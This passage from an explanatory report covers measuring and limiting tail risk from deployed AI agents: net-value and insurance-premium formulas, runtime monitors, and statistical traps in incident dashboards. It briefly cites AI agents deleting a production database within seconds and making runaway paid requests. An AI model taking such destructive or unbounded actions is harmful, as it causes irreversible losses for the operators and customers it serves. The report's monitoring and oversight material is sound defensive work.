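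No one could have foreseen this from the crash rates, which cover only surface streets because Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Crash rates also exclude near misses, such as a car entering a construction zone without hitting anything. But the near misses were known. Potter reports that a federal recall filing in June described more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them after making changes, but the incursions continued. A panel showing incursions per construction zone encountered, before and after the changes, would have been a much better basis for deciding whether to resume.

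Updates are another weakness. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo answers such objections by saying that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data by version would leave too little in each part. It evaluates each new release separately before using it, and says the crash comparison is not meant to show whether the cars are safe enough.

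The DMV judged Waymo's freeway driving by its near misses on freeways and did not let a good record on city streets offset them. The suspension does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because there is no published freeway crash rate to compare.

### Combining the figures into one

A manager choosing between two agents may find that each does better on some of the nine indicators, and may want a single score. A good argument for one is that its formula makes the weights explicit. People who compare separate figures also weigh them against each other, often without saying how, and can give most weight to whichever supports the decision they already prefer.

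Abbas and colleagues propose such a formula, called risk-adjusted deployment efficiency:

net value per request = U − λ × C

U is the value of correct completions, averaged over all requests. C is the expected cost per request defined earlier, which counts only failures with a defensible price. λ converts cost into the same units as value, and equals 1 if both are in dollars.

Each failure that is not given a price has a maximum probability instead, and a system that exceeds it is ruled out whatever its net value. A failure belongs in this group by default if it harms people who did not accept the risk, or if its price would be based only on assumptions. Response time, exposure of private data and use of computing resources also have limits.

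The support agent example shows that it matters a lot where the operator counts a failure. Suppose the average value per task is $1.20, and we compare the current agent with one that adds the $0.30 approval step described earlier, which prevents every severe failure.

| Per task | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Operating cost | $0.40 | $0.70 |
| Minor and moderate failures | $0.40 | $0.40 |
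| Severe failures | $0.75 | $0 |
| Net value if severe failures have a price | −$0.35 | $0.10 |
| Net value if severe failures have a cap instead | $0.40 | $0.10 |

If the net value formula includes a price for severe failures, the agent with the approval step has the higher net value. If the operator leaves severe failures out of the formula and caps their rate instead, the agent without approval has the higher net value. But its rate is one severe failure in 2 million tasks, so a cap of one in 10 million would rule it out, and both methods would lead to the same choice. The danger of using a cap is that an operator could set a loose one and report a net value of $0.40 that leaves out severe failures.

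Abbas and colleagues recognise that operators have an interest in low prices and loose caps, so they argue that operators should not set these alone and should at least publish them with reasons. Each cap should also hold for every affected group, since an average can hide a much higher failure rate among, say, customers who write in a second language. Abbas and colleagues warn that "a score is not a license" to cause harm, and they ask operators to report eight kinds of evidence alongside the score, including failures by severity and the amount of human review. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not test the formula on a real deployment.

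A cap on probability is also hard to enforce. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 10 million tasks fails severely would take 30 million tasks without a severe failure, or more than 12 years of the support agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter target from aviation, the US regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An AI operator can more easily enforce limits on things it controls, such as payment size or the number of databases a token can reach.

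Xu and colleagues combine the figures differently, as an insurance premium:

premium = (1 + margin) × expected loss + tail charge × expected shortfall

The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The formula therefore gives a higher price for an agent with a heavier tail than for one with the same average loss and a lighter tail. The formula applies to episodes, each made up of a customer, a task and a trace, which is the record of what the agent did. Deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank, so the model's name alone is a poor basis for a price.

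However, a tail charge calculated per task can fail to reflect tail risk. Only about 1% of the support agent's tasks fail, so the worst 5% of tasks include every failure, and the expected shortfall is 20 times the average loss, or $23 a task. It would be the same for the three agents compared earlier, whose severe failures cost $15,000, $1.5 million and $15 million but have the same average cost. For severe losses over a whole year, the expected shortfall would be about $2.1 million, $5.8 million and $17 million. An operator who copies the formula should therefore apply it to yearly totals.

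Pricing an agent's risk does not by itself reduce it. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, more accurate premiums left expected shortfall unchanged. Expected shortfall fell only when the system also used the trace to intervene before a loss. The system intervened when the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. By that rule, a $10 review is worthwhile for a deletion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $1.5 million, where the expected loss is $150, but not for a refund with a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 error, where the expected loss is 20 cents.

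On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, these interventions cut expected shortfall by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but had to review 51.3% of episodes instead of 18.8%. This is a promising sign that operators can focus human attention on a minority of tasks.

The researchers used real traces but estimated the losses with fixed rules, and they took the scale of damage from public incidents because no suitable insurance claims exist. Of 300 labels, 295 passed an expert audit, which supports the way the rules classify traces but not the dollar amounts. The researchers also assumed how much of a loss an intervention would prevent. The 72% is therefore better evidence that targeted reviews beat indiscriminate ones than of how much a company would save. The risk score behind the method was only moderately accurate, ranking a dangerous run above a safe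 one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Either kind of score can improve even when a change makes ruinous losses more likely. Suppose a cheaper model saves the support agent's operator $0.20 a task but makes severe failures 20% more likely. Severe failures would then cost an average of $0.90 a task instead of $0.75, so net value would rise by $0.05 a task. But the chance of exhausting the $4 million reserve within a year would rise from 12% to about 18%. The change would improve a score based on average costs but would be blocked by a limit on the chance of exhausting the reserve.

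In the scenario estimates, severe failures cost between $0.08 and $0.75 a task, so the agent's net value ranges from a gain of about $0.32 to a loss of $0.35. A dashboard that showed only one figure would also hide the fact that nobody knows whether the agent makes money.

Hard limits treat a system just over the threshold like one far beyond it, and a carelessly chosen limit can block useful work for little benefit. Limits also give no way to choose between two systems that both comply. It is sensible to apply the limits first, then compare the remaining systems by net value, shown as a range. Abbas and colleagues recommend the same order. The separate indicators should stay visible because they show a manager what to fix, such as a token with too many permissions, which a low score alone does not.

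### Limits that work without a reader

Even a well-chosen limit can't stop an agent if it is only drawn on a chart, so software has to enforce it while the agent is running. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the accounting agent made more than four paid requests a second. No one could have read a dashboard, understood the problem and intervened in time. The dashboard helps people decide what an agent may do.

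Partnership on AI calls for automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen and either stop the agent or pass the problem to a person. They are most needed when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible and the agent has many tools. No single control catches everything, so the organisation recommends controls before an action, during it and across the steps of a task. For the support agent, a separate token for each client, set up in advance, would limit the damage it could do, the $5 limit would end a runaway task, and a hold on deletions would give people time to cancel a mistaken one.

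Automatic stops cost money too. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures. If a monitor wrongly stopped 1% of the support agent's tasks, staff would have to handle 2,000 false alarms a month. At $5 each, these would add $10,000 a month, or $0.05 a task. If the monitor checked only the 300 deletion requests, the same error rate would produce about three false alarms, costing $15.

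## How tail indicators mislead managers

A manager can have accurate figures and still draw the wrong conclusion. Some mistakes are statistical, such as averaging percentiles or inferring a trend from only five incidents. Others come from the staff who supply the figures, especially when their pay depends on what the figures show.

### Averaging percentiles

Suppose a company has two teams. Team A runs 90,000 tasks a month at $1 each. Team B runs 10,000. Most of these also cost $1, but 5% cost $100. The table shows what happens if the share of $100 tasks rises to 15%.

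| Tasks in team B that cost $100 | p99, team A | p99, team B | Average of the two | p99 of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | $1 | $100 | $50.50 | $1 |
| 1,500 (15%) | $1 | $100 | $50.50 | $100 |

The average is wrong in both cases, and so is the average weighted by number of tasks, $10.90. No formula based on the two p99s could work, because they are the same in both cases but the p99 of all tasks differs.

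The same error occurs when software averages percentiles over time. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks an hour at $1 each for 23 hours. In the remaining hour it handles 10,000 tasks, and 5% of them cost $100. The average of the 24 hourly p99s is about $5, but the true p99 for the day is $100, because the average gives the busy hour the same weight as each quiet hour.

Each team should record how many tasks fall into fixed cost bands, such as $1 to $5 or $50 to $100. The company can then add the teams' counts for each band and find which band contains the p99. It should also keep the team figures, because the company-wide p99 can miss expensive tasks. In the first case, the p99 of all tasks is only $1, although team B's 500 expensive tasks account for a third of total spending.

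### Seeing a trend in a few incidents

Suppose an agent causes four severe incidents one year and one the next, on the same number of tasks. A chart would show a 75% fall. But if the underlying rate had not changed, each of the five incidents would have been equally likely to happen in either year. Six of the 32 ways to divide them between the two years put at most one in the second year (one way with none and five with one), so the chance of a fall at least this large is about 19%.

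The same percentage fall is stronger evidence of a real change when the incident counts are larger. If the underlying rate has not changed, a fall from eight incidents to two has about a 5% chance of occurring, and a fall from twelve to three has less than a 2% chance.

Managers also tend to notice the most striking changes. If ten teams each had five severe incidents over two years and no team's underlying rate changed, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one team's count fell from four to one or from five to zero. Companies also usually introduce safeguards after a bad year, when incidents are likely to fall anyway. If an agent averages two severe incidents a year, there is about an 86% chance that a year with four will be followed by a year with fewer.

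American companies have relied on a misleading indicator of workplace safety for about 50 years. They judge safety mainly by the recordable injury rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, tested the rate with 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted statistical models to each company's past rates and checked how well the models predicted later ones.

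The best model predicted the recorded injury rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the researchers describe the rate as 96–98% random. Past rates became reasonably good predictors only with at least 100 months of data. The researchers also calculated that a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.0. To report a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work.

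The study also found no discernible association between injury rates and deaths. This evidence is weaker because deaths are rare, so data from ten companies might not show a modest link. The paper's stated dataset size of 3.26 trillion hours cannot be right, since it would require more than 100 million people working full-time for 15 years. Construction and energy companies funded the work, and they may prefer not to be judged by their injury rates. However, the intervals follow from standard formulas that anyone can check.

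For an AI agent, the dashboard should show the two incident counts with their intervals and leave out the percentage change. Four incidents are consistent with an expected number between about 1.1 and 10.2, and one incident is consistent with an expected number up to about 5.6. A reader who sees those ranges is unlikely to report the drop from four incidents to one as a 75% improvement.

### When an old loss leaves the average

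Suppose the support agent deletes a client's records in March, at a cost of $1.5 million. The company charts its average cost per task, including losses, over the latest twelve months. The deletion adds about $0.63 to that average ($1.5 million divided by 2.4 million tasks). The chart shows about $1.43 a task until the following February, then falls to $0.80 in March because the deletion is no longer in the twelve-month window, although the agent has not improved. A manager who installed a new safeguard that February could easily take credit for the drop.

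A five-year average would reduce the jump to about 13 cents, but it would include data from many old versions of the agent. Giving older months less weight may mislead managers more, because the average would fall a little every month and look like steady progress.

A chart is clearer when it plots operating cost and smaller losses as one line and marks each severe loss separately on its date. The list of largest losses in the previous section also covers only twelve months. An entry should stay on that list until the company has fixed the cause and tested the fix, even if that takes longer.

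### Green lights

Many dashboards show a green light when an indicator is at zero. A light for severe incidents would be green in about 90% of months for the support agent and 82% for an agent that failed severely twice as often, so it would hardly distinguish the two.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and may encourage complacency.

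A dashboard can use grey for "too little evidence" and show the highest rate that is still plausible when no incidents have been recorded. Mengesha and colleagues take a similar approach to trends in AI incidents. They list treating sparse data as an absence of harm among the main problems with raw counts, and they accept "unclassifiable" as a finding. The dashboard also needs a separate mark for missing data, because the incident count drops to zero when the monitoring software stops working.

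### Colour-coded risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with frequency on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a colour, usually green, amber or red. Matrices are easy to read and need little data, which helps explain why so many organisations use them.

In a simple indicator, a risk is green if its frequency and severity are both low, amber if one is high, and red if both are. Suppose the support agent's operator treats frequency as high when it exceeds 100 failures a month and severity as high when it exceeds $10,000.

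| Failure | Number a month | Cost of each | Expected monthly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2,000 | $20 | $40,000 | Amber |
| Moderate | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 | Green |
| Severe | 0.1 | $1.5 million | $150,000 | Amber |

Severe failures get the same colour as minor ones, although they cost almost four times as much in total and are the only failures that could exhaust the company's reserve. Moderate failures cost the same in total as minor ones but get a different colour. If the operator moved the frequency boundary from 100 to 10, moderate failures would turn amber without any change in the agent.

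Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, and different people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the size of a risk is frequency times severity. A risk is green if both values are below 0.5 and amber if only one is. A risk with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is amber, and its size is 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is green, but its size is about 0.14. In this example, every amber risk is smaller than every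 green one, so a manager who dealt with amber risks first would always be putting smaller risks ahead of larger ones.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism of risk matrices on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, mostly using Canadian donor data from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were rarer. The matrix's green cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix ranked the real infections correctly across colours, and the researchers produced a reversed ranking only by adding artificial data points. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

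That verdict seems fair for AI agents too. A matrix can help managers list what might go wrong, but they need the underlying numbers to decide on permissions or reserves. If a company keeps its matrix, better labels help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix did not always convey the risks better than a short text, but people understood it better when the labels rose as steeply as the risks did, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Printing dollar amounts on the severity axis would follow the same principle. The first experiment used members of the British public and imaginary floods, so the results may differ for managers who know the system.

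### Composite scores

A composite score can rise while the most important part of it gets worse. Suppose a dashboard averages four scores out of 100.

| | Success | Speed | Cost | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 90 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 87.5 |
| After it | 98 | 92 | 90 | 75 | 88.75 |

The manager sees a small improvement in the overall score, although safety has fallen by a quarter. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall score.

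Some dashboards give the whole system the colour of its worst indicator. This stops good results from hiding a bad one, but it produces many false alarms. If each of nine independent indicators has a 5% chance of turning red by accident in a given month, at least one will do so in about 37% of months, and people will learn to ignore the colour. A better dashboard shows which indicator crossed its threshold.

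### Comparing figures across a model change

When a company changes an agent's model, it often changes the agent's tasks too. For example, a cautious company might give a new model mostly easy tasks.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery enquiries | 500 failures in 100,000 (0.5%) | 1,080 failures in 180,000 (0.6%) |
| Refunds | 2,000 failures in 100,000 (2.0%) | 480 failures in 20,000 (2.4%) |
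| All tasks | 2,500 failures in 200,000 (1.25%) | 1,560 failures in 200,000 (0.78%) |

The new model fails 20% more often at both kinds of task, but the overall failure rate falls by more than a third. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. After seeing a chart of the overall rate, most managers would assign the new model more refund tasks, the kind it fails at most often.

The company should mark every model change on its charts and compare failure rates separately for each kind of task. If it can run both models at once, it should assign tasks to them at random, which also balances differences that nobody thought to record, such as how angry the customers are. Random assignment gives a quick answer only for common failures. Severe failures are too rare, so the company has to compare the two models in tests. A new model also looks more reliable than it is in its first weeks, because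 people have not yet discovered some of its failures.

### Average repair time

Software companies often judge their response to incidents by the average time to restore service (MTTR). The measure comes from factories, where similar machines break down in similar ways. Software incidents vary far more. Most are short, but a few last many times longer and largely determine the average.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, tested how reliably average repair time reveals a real change. He ran simulations that repeatedly drew incidents at random. His data included 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents from three companies, according to slides published by USENIX. He concluded that average repair time is poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends.

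Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes a similar test with data from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures. According to ITOps Times, the database held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations in 2021. It later grew to more than 10,000 reports. Nash's team compared a company's incidents with a second set in which every incident was 10% shorter. The average should have been 10% lower, but in many of the simulations it rose, and in others it fell by much more than 10%. Only a company with thousands of incidents got results close to the correct 10% reduction, and even those were sometimes wrong.

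When a company has few incidents, its average repair time can rise by chance even though repairs are getting faster. Suppose the standard deviation of repair times is twice their average, and the company has 50 incidents a year. If every repair becomes 10% faster, the yearly average still has roughly a 40% chance of rising. With 1,000 incidents a year, the chance is roughly 12%.

Public reports may also differ from the incidents that companies keep private, and Nash points out that people often disagree about when an incident began or ended. Staff can also lower the average incident duration by logging trivial incidents, without repairing anything faster. If four incidents take ten hours each, logging another 16 that take 15 minutes each reduces the average from ten hours to 2.2 hours.

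An AI operator with only one or two severe incidents a year has even less reason to use the average. The individual times and monthly drills on the sample dashboard are a better guide. Nash also recommends studying near misses, and recording how many people and teams each incident involved to get a better idea of how hard it was to handle.

### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) details the figures managers had seen beforehand.

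In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that its injury rate was the "best ever". That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. Hazardous material escaped from the plant's equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. Better reporting might explain part of the increase, but the equipment was also out of service more often. By August 2004, the refinery accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses that year from fires, leaks and similar accidents.

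BP tracked the number of escapes but did not manage it. Its executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved.

The operators' own display was also misleading. Shortly before the explosion, while they were filling a tower with flammable liquid, it showed a level of 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet. It also showed how much product was leaving the unit but not how much liquid was going in. No later analysis of such data could have corrected the reading, so an AI operator should test its monitors with known failures before relying on them.

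This disaster shows that a site can have good injury figures and a serious danger for years, and the study by Hallowell and colleagues suggests that the problem is not unique to BP. One disaster cannot show how often this happens, because investigators examined the refinery only after it had exploded.

### How bonuses discourage reporting

Suppose the support agent's managers get a bonus in any month with no more than 15 reported moderate incidents. The agent causes about 20 a month. Preventing five of them could take months of work, but if staff report only 70%, the log will contain 14. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when a supervisor rates a borderline case as minor or an employee corrects an account without mentioning it.

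A bonus for avoiding severe incidents mainly rewards luck. The support agent has about a 30% chance of going a full year without one. Halving the risk would raise that chance only to 55%, so a manager who achieved this would still lose the bonus in almost half of all years. De Vesine and Luck warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that both raw incident counts and average repair time create "perverse incentives".

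BP's Texas City refinery shows how far incident reporting can deteriorate. The system that released the liquid had been involved in eight incidents before the explosion. Staff did not record three of them in any BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. The refinery's 2005 business plan, written days before the explosion, listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk.

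BP had adopted a policy called "Just Culture", which promised to punish deliberate violations but not honest mistakes, but the refinery's manager was increasing the use of punishment. Staff also had little reason to think that reports would lead to repairs, because by the end of 2004 the site had completed only 33% of the actions recommended in its process-safety investigations. Staff need evidence that they can report problems safely and that the company will respond, so an AI operator could have someone outside the agent's team receive reports, reserve punishment for reckless conduct, and tell each person who reports a problem within a week what the company will do about it.

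Staff have less reason to hide incidents if any bonus depends on the random reviews described earlier instead of the log. The reviewers should not report to the agent's manager. They should choose which tasks to review themselves and keep the choice secret until the work is complete.

Rewards for near-miss reports can help too, but paying for every report would encourage people to submit trivial ones, so it is better to reward reports that lead to a repair. In March, for example, an employee happened to find a mistaken deletion request in time, and the report exposed a missing alert that could have cost $1.5 million. The company should not set a target for fewer near misses, since staff could meet it by keeping quiet.

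Bonuses can also encourage useful work. At Texas City, staff completed 95% of the required process-safety actions on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible noted that the rate fell after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003, though other changes may have contributed. The Chemical Safety Board also found that staff often ticked off safety steps without doing them, so a company that pays for completed checks should have somebody else verify a sample. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) similarly propose directly assessing workplace safeguards against the most dangerous hazards. For the support agent, that could mean paying a bonus when staff catch fake deletion requests within 24 hours.

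### Overreacting to rare events

A company that pays close attention to the tail can overlook frequent small errors, because a deleted database is more memorable than thousands of minor mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues note that incident databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread harms. A board that learns about AI failures mainly from the news will get the same distorted picture.

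Suppose an agent gives 20,000 customers a month the wrong delivery time, and each loses ten minutes as a result. Together they lose 40,000 hours a year, about as much as 20 full-time employees work. No single mistake would be serious enough to investigate, so a dashboard that shows only severe losses would omit all of them.

Fear of a rare event can also stop useful work. Suppose a shop uses an agent that answers questions but cannot change records. The agent handles 200,000 tasks a month and yields $0.40 of value per task, net of its mistakes. If the board suspends it after reading about a deletion at another company, the shop loses $80,000 a month and prevents no deletions. Customers may also be worse off if the staff who take over are slower or make more mistakes. Before stopping an agent, the board should ask whether that agent could cause the loss the board fears, and how often its human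 or software replacement would fail.

Some extra concern about large losses is reasonable. In experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, people tended to prefer reducing a flood's damage to reducing its likelihood. A company with a limited reserve has good reason to share that preference. But once the reserve can cover the largest possible loss, another dollar spent on reducing large losses may do less good than a dollar spent on ordinary failures.

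For example, after the company separates the support agent's access tokens and adds a confirmation step, the agent's severe failures cost an estimated $18,000 to $180,000 a year. A second approver who caught half of those failures would save between $9,000 and $90,000. Minor failures still cost $480,000 a year, so a repair that prevented half of them would save $240,000. If each measure cost $50,000 a year, the repair would be the better choice, and the second approver might not pay for itself.

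The dashboard can show the expected yearly loss from minor, moderate and severe failures side by side, with a range for the severe ones. It should also show the most that a single action could cost, because comparing the averages is enough only if the company could absorb a loss of that size.
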